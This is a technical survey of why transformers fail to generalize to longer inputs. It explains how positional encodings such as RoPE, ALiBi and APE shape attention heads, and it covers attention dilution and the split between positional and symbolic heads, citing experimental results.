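# Length-generalization failures and positional circuits in transformers

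## How position reaches an attention head

A transformer is the kind of neural network used in today's large language models. It takes a sequence of tokens (words, pieces of words or single digits), turns each one into a vector of numbers, and combines information across the vectors to predict the next token. Length generalization means performing correctly on inputs longer than any in the training data. Transformers often fail at this, even on tasks whose rule is the same at every length. Researchers mostly study it on copying, counting and addition, where missing knowledge can't explain a failure.

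*Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly* (Zhou, Alon and colleagues, 2024) examined the mistakes that models trained on ten-digit sums made on eleven-digit sums. The models often added digits that stood next to the right ones. Rewriting the problems so that matching digits stood side by side did not help, and the mistake moved to neighbouring places in the answer. The models did reasonably well on ten-digit sums, so single-digit addition is unlikely to be the problem. They had trouble locating the digits, and transformers use attention heads to locate tokens.

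### One attention head

Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, introduced the transformer along with the attention formula that it still uses. A head multiplies each token's vector $z$ by three trained matrices, which yields a query $q = W_Q z$, a key $k = W_K z$ and a value $v = W_V z$. The query works like a search term and the key like the label it has to match. The value is the content that the head passes on. For token $i$ attending to token $j$, with queries and keys of length $d$, the head computes

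$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i^\top k_j}{\sqrt{d}}, \qquad a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{m \le i} e^{s_{im}}}, \qquad o_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, v_j .$$

The attention score $s_{ij}$ is high when the query and key point the same way. The softmax, the middle expression, turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and the output $o_i$ is the average of the values under those weights. The sums stop at $i$ because the causal mask sets the score of every later token to minus infinity, which makes its weight zero. Without the mask, a model in training could copy the token it has to predict.

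A layer consists of several heads in parallel, followed by an MLP (multilayer perceptron), a small network that processes each token's vector separately. Only heads move information between tokens, so an MLP can add two digits only after heads have copied both into the same token's vector. Heads and MLPs add their results to the token's vector, so later layers work on vectors that contain information from other tokens. A circuit is a set of heads and MLPs, often in different layers, that together carry out one identifiable step of a task.

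Nothing in the formula refers to token order. If the vectors contain no position information, shuffling the tokens before $i$ leaves the head's output at $i$ unchanged, because each value keeps the same score. The designer therefore has to put position into the query, the key or the score. *Higher-Dimensional Rotary Position Embedding* (2026) gives the general form for queries and keys as $q_i = f_q(x_i, i)$ and $k_j = f_k(x_j, j)$, where $x$ is the token's embedding, its vector before any position information is added.

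### Where position enters

The model computes a token's position encoding from a number called the position ID. In the usual scheme, described in *Position Coupling* (2024), the IDs are consecutive integers, counted here from 0.

Learned absolute encoding (APE) has one trained vector $p_t$ for each position ID and adds it to the embedding before the first layer, so that $z_t = x_t + p_t$. With $W = W_Q^\top W_K$, the first layer's score, apart from the factor $1/\sqrt{d}$, multiplies out to

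$$x_i^\top W x_j + x_i^\top W p_j + p_i^\top W x_j + p_i^\top W p_j .$$

The first term depends on content alone and the last on position alone.

Sinusoidal encoding also adds a vector, but computes it from a formula. Each pair of neighbouring coordinates in the vector for position $t$ is $\sin(t/10000^{2c/D})$ and $\cos(t/10000^{2c/D})$, where $c$ numbers the pairs and $D$ is the length of the vector. Vaswani and colleagues found that this performed almost the same as learned vectors, and preferred it because it might extrapolate to longer sequences. Press, Smith and Lewis (2021) found little extrapolation in *Train Short, Test Long*. They trained a sinusoidal language model on sequences of 512 tokens, and its predictions improved with up to 20 extra tokens, held steady until about 50, and then got worse.

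*RoFormer* (Su, Lu and colleagues, 2021) introduced rotary encoding (RoPE), which leaves the embeddings unchanged and acts inside every layer. It splits queries and keys into pairs of coordinates and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the position ID, with some pairs rotating faster than others. The score becomes $(R_i q_i)^\top (R_j k_j)/\sqrt{d}$, where $R_t$ is the rotation for position $t$. The two rotations partly cancel, so position affects the score only through the distance $i-j$.

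Two further schemes add a number directly to the score. *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues, 2019) introduced the T5 relative bias, a trained table $r$ with an entry for each distance up to a threshold $K$. The head adds $r_{\min(i-j,\,K)}$, so all distances from $K$ upwards share one entry. Press and colleagues proposed the second scheme, ALiBi, in the same paper as their sinusoidal tests. ALiBi subtracts $m(i-j)$, a penalty that grows linearly with distance. The slope $m$ is fixed during training and differs from head to head (1/2, 1/4 and so on down to 1/256 in a layer of eight heads).

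Finally, a decoder can work with no positional encoding (NoPE), which leaves the causal mask as its only source of order. In *The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers*, Kazemnejad, Padhi and colleagues (2023) proved that some setting of the parameters lets the first layer of such a decoder recover absolute positions, and that later layers can turn these into distances. For example, suppose every input begins with the same start marker and a head spreads its attention evenly over the tokens the mask allows. The marker then gets an attention weight of 1/2 at the second position, 1/3 at the third and 1/4 at the fourth, so later layers can compute a token's position from that weight.

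Now suppose that all training sequences had four tokens, at positions 0 to 3, and a fifth token arrives at position 4.

| Encoding | Position value that training never used |
|---|---|
| APE | The vector $p_4$, which training never adjusted |
| Sinusoidal | The vector for position 4, which the formula defines but no training example contained |
| RoPE | The rotation for distance 4, between the fifth token and the first |
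| T5 bias | The table entry for distance 4 if $K$ is at least 4, otherwise none |
| ALiBi | The penalty $4m$, on the first token only |
| NoPE | None, though fractions such as 1/5 are new |

In a head that attends to the previous token, the fifth token's query under APE contains $p_4$, so every score computed from that query has an untrained component. Under RoPE, the step from position 4 back to position 3 involves the same rotation as the step from 3 back to 2, which occurred in every training sequence. Of the fifth token's five scores, only the one with the first token involves a new distance. Under every encoding, however, the softmax divides its weight among five tokens, whereas in training it had at most four.

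### Positional and symbolic heads

A positional encoding makes position available to an attention head, and training determines whether the head uses it. A positional head attends to tokens based on where they are, while a symbolic head attends to them based on what they are. Suppose a head attending from M in the sequence K, B, R, M puts most of its weight on B, and we then swap K and B. If the weight stays on the second slot, which now holds K, the head acted positionally. If the weight follows B to the first slot, the head acted symbolically.

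*Positional versus Symbolic Attention Heads* (Urrutia, Sanchez Macias and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact definition of positional and symbolic behavior. A head acts positionally on an input if its scores from token $i$ stay the same however the earlier tokens' contents are reordered, and symbolically if each score moves with its token. The definition applies to one head on one input, so the same head may behave differently on another input, and many heads mix the two behaviors.

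RoPE allows both positional and symbolic heads. Urrutia and colleagues construct a positional head by giving every token the same key, so only the rotation distinguishes one token from another. In their symbolic construction, the keys differ and the rotation is so slow that it barely affects content matching over the trained lengths.

### Four ways to fail at greater length

The most literal failure is a position value that was never trained. In *Relative Positions Generalize, Absolute Positions Memorize*, Singh, Mishra and Raut (2026) explain that with APE, a vector such as $p_4$ is never used during training, so its gradient is exactly zero at every step. It keeps its random starting value, or shrinks towards zero if training includes weight decay. Either way, it holds no information about the task.

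A head can also fail when every position value is familiar, because the task requires an offset that was never the correct one in training. The offset is the distance between the token doing the attending and the token it must attend to. For "attend to the previous token", it is always 1. *A Positional Realizability Theory of Length Generalization in Single-Head Attention* (Han, Chai and Wang, 2026) includes a copying task in which the second half of the sequence repeats the first, so the offset is half the length, or 2 in a sequence of four tokens and 3 in a sequence of six. A model trained on four-token sequences has already encountered distance 3, between the first and last tokens, but never as the correct offset. Copying therefore has a growing offset, and a relative encoding such as RoPE does not by itself remove the difficulty.

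Attention dilution means that the correct token's share of attention shrinks as the number of tokens grows, even if its lead in score stays the same. If its score exceeds every other score by 3, each wrong token gets about a twentieth of its weight. The correct token then receives 87% of the attention among 4 tokens, 34% among 40, and less than 5% among 400. It still ranks first among 400 tokens, but the head's output consists mostly of other tokens' values. *Length Generalization of Causal Transformers without Position Encoding* (2024) links the failures of NoPE to this dilution. NoPE has no position values that could go untrained, and it lost less performance than other models as the text grew longer, but it also failed beyond a certain range.

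The remaining possibility is that the heads retrieve the right tokens and a later step outside attention makes the error. Zhou and colleagues divide addition into finding the two digits and summing them with the carry. They expect finding the digits to be harder at new lengths, because the summing step has only a finite number of possible inputs. When they sorted wrong answers by whether a carry was involved, they found no significant difference, which counts against carrying as the main obstacle. However, they compared only outputs, and an MLP that gets digits wrong regardless of the carry would produce the same result.

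### What each kind of evidence can establish

Most of the experiments score their models by exact-match accuracy, the share of outputs in which every token is correct. This measure gets stricter as outputs get longer. A model that gets each digit right 99% of the time, independently of the others, would score about 90% on ten-digit answers and 37% on hundred-digit answers, even though its per-digit accuracy is the same. Zhou and colleagues found something similar in their hundred-digit sums, where over 90% of the errors in wrong answers were single-digit mistakes, excluding two runs that failed almost completely. A drop in exact-match accuracy at longer lengths therefore shows that a model fails, but not much about how it fails.

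An attention map, which records the weights $a_{ij}$, gives more direct evidence of the mechanism. In one experiment by Singh and colleagues, a two-layer APE transformer learned to output the token three places back. At trained lengths, one head's attention peaked at the right offset. At three times the longest trained length, the peak had spread out and accuracy had fallen to 0.37. This correlation doesn't establish the cause. The change in the head's attention may have caused the errors, or a disturbance earlier in the computation may have affected this head and other components together. Maps are more informative in a model with one layer, one head and no MLP, because all information from earlier tokens has to reach the output through the weights on the map. This is a good reason to study such small models, though larger ones may work differently.

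Comparing attention maps between models gives even weaker evidence. Kazemnejad and colleagues compared the attention of trained NoPE models with that of models using other encodings and found it most similar to that of models using the T5 bias. At each layer, they measure the distance between two models as the distance between their most similar pair of heads, so a single matching pair can make two otherwise different layers look close. They draw only a tentative conclusion, which seems right.

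Causal evidence requires an intervention. In an ablation, the researcher deletes a head's output or replaces it with an average, then measures how much performance drops. A large drop shows that the model depends on that head for those inputs. It does not show what the head computes, and a small drop may only mean that another head does the same work. Activation patching is more specific. The researcher runs the model on two inputs, copies an internal vector from one run into the other, and checks whether the answer changes to match. If it does, that vector carried the information that separates the two inputs. Urrutia and colleagues list the locality of such interventions among the limits of current methods, since each result concerns particular vectors on particular inputs.

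The most direct test for length generalization is to change the attention weights while the trained model runs on a long input. If forcing a failing head to attend to the correct token restores the right answer, misplaced attention caused the error and the later steps still work. Otherwise, something else is broken too. A gentler version adjusts the temperature, a number that divides all of a head's scores, making the softmax sharper or flatter. *Length Generalization of Causal Transformers without Position Encoding* reports that tuning a single temperature significantly improved NoPE on long inputs. Changing the temperature does not reorder a given set of scores, so the gain is evidence for dilution and against the idea that the heads had simply picked the wrong tokens.

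Proofs about positional encoding often describe something other than a trained model. Kazemnejad and colleagues prove that suitable weights exist for NoPE, but not that training finds them. The zero-gradient argument for APE, by contrast, applies to any actual training run in which the position never occurred. Han and colleagues prove exact statements about when a single head that uses only position will carry its choice of token over to longer inputs. Their guarantee covers an idealized pattern of scores that they fit directly to the task, and they state that it does not certify a trained transformer. Their main theorem does not cover tasks in which the right token depends on content, such as addition and sorting.

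## Retrieving a token at a fixed distance

The simplest task for a positional head is to fetch the token a fixed number of places back. Singh and colleagues trained a one-layer model with a single head and no MLP on only this task. Each input is a sequence of random tokens from a vocabulary of 20. The head attends from the last token and has to output the token $K$ places before it, so if $K$ is 3 and the input ends in F, C, A, H, the answer is F. Guessing gives an accuracy of 0.05.

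Training used inputs of 8 to 16 tokens, and the tests went up to 48. With $K=1$, the RoPE head's average accuracy over eight training runs fell slowly, from 1.00 at length 12 to 0.83 at length 48. The APE head also reached 1.00 at trained lengths but scored only about 0.07 beyond them, hardly better than guessing. The attention maps show that, on average, the RoPE head attended most to the token exactly $K$ places back, in every run and at every length. The APE head stopped doing so as soon as the input was longer than any in training.

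### Why RoPE keeps its offset

RoPE's dependence on distance alone follows from how rotations combine. Turning a pair of coordinates back by the angle for position $n$ and then forward by the angle for position $t$ amounts to a single turn by the angle for $t-n$. In matrix form, $R_n^\top R_t = R_{t-n}$. Let $q = W_Q x_n$ be the query at position $n$ and $k = W_K x_t$ the key at position $t$, both before rotation. The score is then

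$$\sqrt{d}\, s_{nt} = (R_n q)^\top (R_t k) = q^\top (R_n^\top R_t)\, k = q^\top R_{t-n}\, k .$$

The score depends on the two positions only through their difference, $t-n$. With $K=3$, the correct token has $t-n=-3$ whether the input has 16 tokens or 48, so the same pair of tokens gets the same score at both lengths. This holds for any weights.

It leaves a gap, though. An input of 48 tokens contains distances up to 47, and nothing in the identity stops a token 40 places back from scoring higher than the correct one. Singh and colleagues deal with this by looking at average scores. Let $m_Q$ and $m_K$ be the average query and the average key before rotation, taken over all token contents. Suppose that training makes the average query equal to the average key turned back by $K$ positions, $m_Q = R_{-K}\, m_K$. Then the average score at distance $\delta$ is, up to a constant factor,

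$$\sum_c p_c \cos\big((\delta-K)\,\theta_c\big),$$

where $\theta_c$ is the angle by which pair $c$ turns per position and $p_c$ is the squared length of $m_K$ in that pair. At $\delta=K$ every cosine equals 1. At other distances the pairs fall out of step, because they turn at different speeds, and the sum is lower. With the usual angles and equal weight on every pair, the sum at four or more places from the target reached at most 75% of its peak.

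The trained heads came close to this arrangement. For $K=3$, the cosine similarity between the average query and the turned-back average key was 0.87, where 1 means they point the same way. Without the turn, it was −0.40. Singh and colleagues prove that only this alignment gives the target the highest total the cosines can reach. They do not prove that training finds it, so the only evidence for that is the measurements.

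One of their control experiments shows why the step matters. They trained a RoPE head without the softmax, using the raw scores divided by the input length as weights. With $K=2$, it scored 0.96 at trained lengths and 0.07 at length 48, while the ordinary head stayed at 1.00. The distance identity holds for both heads, so it can't fully explain RoPE's success. Training constrains the scores only at distances seen in training. The head without a softmax fitted those distances, but its scores at longer ones were more or less arbitrary, and it showed almost none of the alignment (0.11, against 0.83 with the softmax).

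When the head retrieves the immediate neighbour ($K=1$), the average score instead peaks at distance 0, on the query's own token, and the head relies on token content to lower that score. This may be why $K=1$ generalized less well than $K=2$.

### Attention dilution

The RoPE head attends most to the right token at every length, but that token's weight shrinks as the input grows. Write $\phi(\delta)$ for the average score at distance $\delta$. In an input of $L$ tokens, the correct token's weight is

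$$a(L) = \frac{e^{\phi(K)}}{\sum_{\delta=0}^{L-1} e^{\phi(\delta)}} = \frac{1}{1+(L-1)\,\bar r_L}.$$

Dividing the numerator and denominator by $e^{\phi(K)}$ gives the second form, where $\bar r_L$ is the mean ratio of a wrong token's weight to the correct token's weight. Every extra token adds a positive term to the denominator, so the correct token's weight falls.

If $\bar r_L$ barely changes with length, two constants are enough to describe the fall, and Singh and colleagues fitted $a(L) \approx 1/(\alpha + c(L-1))$. For $K=3$ they obtained $\alpha=1.00$ and $c=0.0096$, so a wrong token gets about 1% of the correct token's weight. At the longest trained length and the longest tested length, this gives

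$$a(16) \approx \frac{1}{1.00+0.0096\times 15} \approx 0.87, \qquad a(48) \approx \frac{1}{1.00+0.0096\times 47} \approx 0.69 .$$

A weight of 0.69 need not reduce accuracy. With $K=2$, the measured weight at length 48 was also 0.69, and the head's accuracy still rounded to 1.00. The remaining 0.31 goes to 47 other tokens, and no single wrong answer receives much of it.

Weight and accuracy are less closely related for $K=1$. The fitted constants (0.82 and 0.0220) give a weight of about 0.54 at length 48, where accuracy was 0.83. If every input had a weight of 0.54 on the correct token, the model should still answer correctly. The errors presumably come from inputs in which one wrong token gets far more weight than average, but the fitted law can't identify those inputs because it describes only averages.

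The weight falls more slowly in larger heads. For $K=2$, the constant $c$ was 0.0171 with vectors of length 32, 0.0070 with length 64 and 0.0004 with length 128. A longer vector contains more rotating pairs, which makes the peak in the scores sharper. When Singh and colleagues instead split the 64 coordinates among four heads, the average peak weight at length 48 fell from 0.69 to 0.30. Each of these settings had only one training run, but the drop is consistent with each smaller head having fewer rotating pairs.

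### Position pinning

APE fails much more abruptly. If $K=2$ and the input has 48 tokens, the query contains the position vector $p_{47}$ and the correct key contains $p_{45}$. Training only used position vectors up to $p_{15}$, so neither vector received a gradient, and no learned position information connects the two tokens.

The vectors $p_0$ to $p_{15}$ still contain what the head learned. One part of the APE score, $x_i^\top W p_j$, depends on the query's content and the key's position but not on the query's position, so it can give one of these positions a high score however long the input gets. Singh and colleagues found that the head's average attention peaked at a fixed position inside the trained range regardless of input length, a pattern called position pinning. This average was taken over many inputs, so the head may attend elsewhere on any particular one.

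The pinned position depends on weight decay, the training setting that steadily shrinks unused parameters:

| Weight decay | Average pinned position | Accuracy beyond trained lengths |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.3 | 0.08 |
| 0.0001 | 11.7 | 0.10 |
| 0.01 | 12.7 | 0.09 |

With strong decay, the head settles near position 13, the correct answer for the longest training inputs (their last token is at position 15, and $K$ is 2). Without decay, the untrained vectors are about as long as the trained ones; decay shrinks them almost to zero. Accuracy is close to guessing in both cases, so the length of these vectors has little effect on it.

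Singh and colleagues tried three repairs that need no retraining, and all left accuracy at 0.05 to 0.06. They stretched the trained table over the longer input by interpolating between its vectors, gave every later position the last trained vector, and rescaled the position IDs to fit the old range. Squeezing 48 positions into the space of 16 leaves neighbouring tokens a third of a step apart, so the token two places back appears at two thirds of a step, a distance the head never learned to attend to. Reusing the last vector gives the final 33 tokens the same position, so the head can't distinguish the correct one. Training with randomly drawn position IDs does help, because it trains the later vectors too.

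The difference between the encodings also appears in a larger model. Singh and colleagues' two-layer model, which has four heads per layer and retrieves the token three places back at every position, kept an accuracy of 1.00 up to length 48 with RoPE. With APE, its accuracy was 0.66, 0.51 and 0.37 at lengths 24, 32 and 48. The APE model still answered correctly at the first 16 positions, which are the trained range, and performed at chance on the rest. Its overall accuracy fell because those 16 positions make up a smaller share of longer sequences (0.67, 0.50 and 0.33 at the three lengths).

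### ALiBi and the T5 bias

ALiBi and the T5 bias also depend only on distance, so any offset a head learns with them carries over to longer inputs. They differ from RoPE in which offsets a head can learn. In experiments by Singh and colleagues, a head with a T5-style table could learn either $K=1$ or $K=2$, but its accuracy on long inputs fell to 0.44 because all distant tokens share one table entry and together receive considerable attention weight. The ALiBi head scored about 0.97 with $K=1$ but only 0.11 to 0.13 with $K=2$, where it still attended to the token one place back.

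Han and colleagues prove why ALiBi is so limited. Ignoring content, the ALiBi score for the token at position $j$ is $-m(i-j)$. This is a straight line in $j$, so over a finite range its highest point is at one end. Picking out a token in between would require a score that rises up to that token and falls after it. Because ALiBi's score falls with distance, the query's own token always scores highest. A head that used only ALiBi's position information could not pick out even the previous token, at any length.

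The head can use content to solve $K=1$ by learning query and key matrices under which every token matches poorly with itself. This suppresses the query's own token and leaves the previous token as the nearest one. For $K=2$ the head would also have to suppress the previous token, which can be any token. Singh and colleagues describe self-suppression for their RoPE head with $K=1$, and extending it to ALiBi is an inference. The inference is consistent with the numbers, because suppression by content would also affect the previous token when it is the same as the query's token. This happens for one input in 20, so accuracy should be slightly below perfect.

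Han and colleagues trained ALiBi models on the same task and got a different result. Their model with one layer and one head scored 0.18, while a model with two layers and four heads per layer scored 1.00. The small model had not learned the task at trained lengths either, so the two papers' results conflict over whether training can find a solution, not over length generalization. ALiBi's fixed slope may explain the small model's failure, though neither paper tests this. A single head has a slope of 1/256, the shallowest in an eight-head layer, which raises the previous token's score by only 0.07 relative to a token 20 places back.

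### Which offsets carry over

Han and colleagues generalize from these cases with a number, $\alpha_L$ (unrelated to the $\alpha$ in the dilution law), which they calculate without training a transformer. They fit the scores of a single head that uses only position on inputs of 20 tokens, so that each query position gives its highest score to the token the task requires. Then they keep the fitted parameters and compute the scores for a longer input of $L$ tokens. $\alpha_L$ is the share of the new query positions at which the correct token still has the highest score. It is 1 for RoPE and the previous-token task, and 0 for copying, where the required offset is half the length of the input.

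Their main theorem explains this difference for relative encodings. Suppose that a head's score depends only on distance and has a single highest value, at distance $c$. Any token with at least $c$ tokens before it will then attend exactly $c$ places back, no matter how long the input is. The head can succeed on long inputs only if the task asks for that same distance almost everywhere. More precisely, some head of this kind reaches $\alpha_L \to 1$ as $L$ grows if and only if two conditions hold:

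- There is an offset $\delta^*$ such that the share of new query positions requiring any other offset shrinks to zero.
- The encoding allows a head whose highest score is at $\delta^*$ and which also solves the task at the trained length.

Retrieving the token three places back meets both conditions under RoPE. Under ALiBi it fails the second, because the peak is always at distance 0. A task that alternates between one and two places back fails the first condition, and no head gets more than half of the positions right. A few exceptions to a fixed offset are harmless. For example, if the required offset is 1 everywhere except at positions that are perfect squares, the exceptions become rarer as the sequence grows, and $\alpha_L$ still approaches 1.

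Copying fails the first condition because its offset keeps growing. A head that peaks at distance 30 can copy inputs of 59 or 60 tokens, but not longer ones.

The scores must have a single highest value. If a head's score kept rising with distance, the head would always attend to the first token, and its offset would grow with the input. RoPE's slowest rotation does rise in this way over thousands of positions, so a RoPE head that always finds the first token is possible in principle, but the fitting procedure did not find one. On that task, the fitted RoPE scores picked the correct token at 80% of the new positions at length 30, but only 4% at length 512.

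To see whether trained models behave like these fitted heads, Han and colleagues took 2,625 accuracy measurements. They combined five encodings, seven tasks, three model sizes, five test lengths from 30 to 80, and five training runs each, with training inputs of at most 20 tokens. The theory describes the smallest size, with one layer and one head, which accounts for a third of the measurements. At that size there are 35 combinations of encoding and task. Six of them reached an accuracy of at least 0.5 on the new positions, and all six had an $\alpha_L$ of 1.00. None of the other 29 had an $\alpha_L$ above 0.36. Some of the results for inputs of 60 tokens were:

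| Encoding and task | $\alpha_L$ | Accuracy, one layer and one head | Accuracy, two layers and four heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoPE, five places back | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| RoPE, previous token | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| RoPE, copying | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| APE, first token | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| APE, previous token | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| ALiBi, previous token | 0.00 | 0.18 | 1.00 |
| ALiBi, first token | 0.00 | 0.15 | 1.00 |

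The APE rows show that attending to a fixed position is a problem only when the task is to retrieve a token at a fixed distance. When the target was instead the first token, or the token at position 2 or 5, APE models retrieved it perfectly on inputs up to 80 tokens long. RoPE did worse on the immediate neighbour than on a token further back, as Singh and colleagues also found.

The clean separation is weaker evidence than it looks, because in 20 of the 35 combinations, including every copying model, the model never got above 80% at the trained lengths. The copying results therefore show a single head failing to copy inputs of 10 to 20 tokens, not a model that learned to copy short inputs and then failed on long ones. This still fits the reasoning behind the theorem, because even in that range inputs of different lengths require different offsets, and one peak can't serve them all. Han and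 colleagues also report that $\alpha_L$ predicted the results no better than the rule of thumb that relative encodings suit fixed distances and absolute encodings suit fixed positions, so the theorem is more useful for explaining that rule than for predicting results.

A low $\alpha_L$ is also a weak predictor of how larger models perform. The two ALiBi rows have an $\alpha_L$ of 0, yet the larger model solved both tasks, which Han and colleagues attribute to its use of content. They found one mismatch that content doesn't explain. When they slowed RoPE's rotations to 3% of their usual speed, $\alpha_L$ for fetching the token three places back dropped to 0, but a trained single-head model still scored 0.88. They don't explain why. The theorem covers only a single head that uses nothing but position, so it doesn't apply to addition.

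### Where RoPE does worse than no encoding

RoPE fetched a token at a fixed distance most reliably in these experiments, although ALiBi sometimes did better at fetching the previous token. In *Disentangling the Expressivity of RoPE*, Jerad, Svete and colleagues (2026) found limits to this advantage, both in RoPE's arithmetic and in the tasks it suits.

A head that retrieves the token $K$ places back should give that token the highest score, but rounding can produce ties. RoPE's fastest pair of coordinates turns by one radian per position, so a head that used only this pair would give a token $\delta$ places back a score proportional to $\cos(\delta-K)$. In exact arithmetic, no other whole-number distance ties with $K$, because no nonzero whole number of radians is a whole number of turns. But 44 radians is almost exactly seven turns, so a token 44 places beyond the target scores 0.9998 times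 as much as the target. At 710 places beyond it, the cosine differs from 1 by about two parts in a billion. Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds this cosine to exactly 1, so the two tokens get the same score.

Jerad and colleagues prove that a RoPE head can attend to the token a fixed distance back as long as rounding doesn't erase the gap between that token's score and the next highest. Some angle and level of precision work for any chosen length, but the guarantee for a given head ends at a particular length. A real head may still work beyond that length, because their construction uses a single rotation speed, and a head that combines many speeds, like those of Singh and colleagues, should have near-ties much less often.

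Their experiments bear more directly on whether RoPE can harm length generalization. They trained transformers to classify strings of up to 40 symbols and tested them on lengths from 41 to 500. They scored each run by the longest length up to which it made no mistakes, then averaged the scores over 15 runs. For RoPE they tried seven values of the base, the constant (usually 10,000) that sets how slowly the slower pairs turn.

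To decide whether a string ends with the letter a, a model that gives its answer just after the string has to look one place back. RoPE did better than NoPE at six of the seven bases. The exception must have been the usual one, because it had the lowest average of the seven, an error-free length of only 45.5. On the other two tasks, NoPE beat RoPE at every base:

| Task | Average error-free length, NoPE | Average error-free length, RoPE (range over seven bases) |
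|---|---|---|
| Does the string start with a? | 470.5 | 146.9 to 402.9 |
| Does the string contain ab? | 92.9 | 46.1 to 61.9 |

Both tasks require a model to detect a symbol that may be very far back in the input. The score for a match between a query and a key changes with distance under RoPE but not under NoPE, and Jerad and colleagues suggest that this change disturbs the search for distant symbols. The first-letter result agrees with Han and colleagues' fitted heads, which failed to locate the first token under RoPE as the input grew.

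Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn (2026), in *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers*, cite these experiments as evidence that RoPE "may in fact impair empirical length generalization". The experiments support that claim for tasks that depend on distant symbols, but not in general, since RoPE helped with looking one place back for most bases. The scoring is also strict, because a single mistake at length 46 ends the count. The RoPE head of Singh and colleagues would also score poorly under it at $K=1$, although it was still right 83% of the time at three times its longest trained length.

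Jerad and colleagues rotated every coordinate in these RoPE models. They conjecture that leaving some coordinates unrotated, or mixing RoPE and NoPE attention, would improve performance on distant symbols while still letting the model retrieve tokens a short distance back, but they did not train a model to test this.

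## Following positions compared with following symbols

A head that retrieves a token at a fixed distance has that distance built into its weights. In many tasks the distance depends on the input, so the head has to read it from a token. Urrutia and colleagues compared this kind of lookup with lookup by content, using two tasks they designed with the same structure, in which a model follows a chain of pointers to an answer. Each pointer is a distance in the number task and a letter to search for in the letter task.

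### A two-hop example of each task

An input for the number task is a row of letters followed by a row of numbers. The last number gives how many places to jump back. If the jump lands on another number, that number gives the next jump, and the chain ends at the first letter. A shortened example is:

k d r m 1 4 5 2

The final 2 points two places back, to the 4. The 4 points four places back, to d, so the answer after two hops is d.

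In the letter task every token is a pair of symbols, and the second symbol names the first letter of the next pair:

a3 b7 c1 e5 da fb gc hf

The final pair, hf, points to fb, the pair that starts with f. That pair points to b7, the pair that starts with b. Because b7 ends in a number, the chain stops and b7 is the answer.

The real inputs all had 17 tokens: eight possible answers, eight pointers and a final query token. Chains of one, two, three and four hops were equally common. Urrutia and colleagues trained a separate RoPE model for each task, with 12 layers and one head per layer.

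### Scoring a head as positional or symbolic

The scores used to classify the heads come from an earlier paper, *Decoupling Positional and Symbolic Attention Behavior in Transformers* (Urrutia, Salas and colleagues, 2025). They measure how close a head is to being purely positional (its attention scores are invariant when the earlier tokens are permuted) or purely symbolic (its attention scores are equivariant, so each one moves with its token).

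The calculation swaps two tokens, $i$ and $j$, and compares the attention weights on their two slots before the swap, $(a_i, a_j)$, with those after it, $(a'_i, a'_j)$. The positional score $P$ and the symbolic score $S$ are weighted averages of cosine similarities over many swaps:

$$P = \sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\cos\!\big[(a'_i,a'_j),\,(a_i,a_j)\big], \qquad S = \sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\cos\!\big[(a'_i,a'_j),\,(a_j,a_i)\big].$$

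The factors $w_{ij}$ add up to 1 and are largest for pairs of tokens that received very different amounts of attention. Suppose two slots have weights of 0.8 and 0.1. If the weights are still 0.8 and 0.1 after the swap, this pair contributes a similarity of 1 to $P$ and 0.25 to $S$. If they become 0.1 and 0.8, it contributes 0.25 to $P$ and 1 to $S$.

If both slots have a weight of 0.1 before and after, both similarities are 1. A head can therefore score high on both measures, but only by spreading its attention evenly. Urrutia, Salas and colleagues prove a version of this for the attention scores. Let $D_{\text{pos}}$ be the average squared change in a slot's attention score when the contents move, and $D_{\text{sym}}$ the average squared change in a token's attention score when the token moves. The variance of the scores over the earlier tokens is then at most $D_{\text{pos}} + D_{\text{sym}}$.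 If both terms are zero, the scores depend on neither content nor position, so they are all equal.

In the 2025 experiments, Urrutia and colleagues gave Gemma-2-2b-it, a small open language model from Google, a list of 256 people and the colors they like, followed by a question about one person. Heads in early layers tended to be positional and those in late layers symbolic. But symbolic behavior dominated when the question was about the first person on the list, and positional behavior gradually took over as the person in question was placed closer to the end.

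They also computed the scores separately for each rotating pair of coordinates. Slowly rotating pairs behaved symbolically and moderately fast ones positionally, while some of the fastest scored high on both, which implies nearly uniform attention. To test whether rotation speed causes the difference, they trained one-head models that each had a single speed. These models learned to fetch the token at a given slot only when the rotation was fairly fast, and to look up a matching symbol only when it was slow. *Full Attention Strikes Back* (2026) applies the same property to large models, using only the slow pairs to select relevant distant tokens.

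Researchers can also classify heads without swapping tokens. *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone* (2026) compares how much of a RoPE head's query-key matrix changes with distance and how much stays constant. This method requires no prompts, but it measures a head's capacity to use position, whereas the swap scores measure what the head does on a given input.

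### Pure heads and accuracy

Before training, the random weights in Urrutia and colleagues' models spread attention almost evenly, so every head scored high on both measures. During training, the two scores separated. Urrutia and colleagues call a head pure when one score is high and the other is low. In both tasks, accuracy reached its maximum only when the heads had become pure.

The number model learned one-hop inputs first, then two, three and four hops, while pure positional heads appeared one after another. The letter model learned all four chain lengths at almost the same time, around when the last necessary symbolic head appeared in the final layer. The letter model ended up with only symbolic heads, while the number model had both symbolic and positional heads.

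The rotation speeds fit this division. In the number model, heads in the first four layers relied on pairs that turn by about 0.9 to 1 radian per position on average, while heads from the sixth layer onwards relied on pairs that turn by less than 0.006 radians. In the letter model, every layer after the first averaged less than 0.012 radians. All this evidence is correlational, because Urrutia and colleagues did not remove a pure head or change its attention to see whether accuracy fell.

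### The Index and Retrieval operations

Attention maps for correctly solved inputs suggest that the pure heads carry out two main operations. One of them, Index, works by position. At a number $N$, it copies the token $N$ places back if that token is a letter, and otherwise changes nothing. In the example above, the first application replaces the 4 with d. It leaves the final 2 unchanged because the token two places back is still the 4. By the second application that token is d, so d replaces the 2. The answer moves forward along the chain one hop per layer, and later layers pass it on unchanged.

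Retrieval is symbolic. When a pair ends in a letter, retrieval finds the earlier pair that starts with that letter and copies the whole pair. Applying this once replaces the final hf with fb, and applying it again replaces fb with b7. Some trained models departed from this scheme by learning shortcuts that complete more than one hop in a layer.

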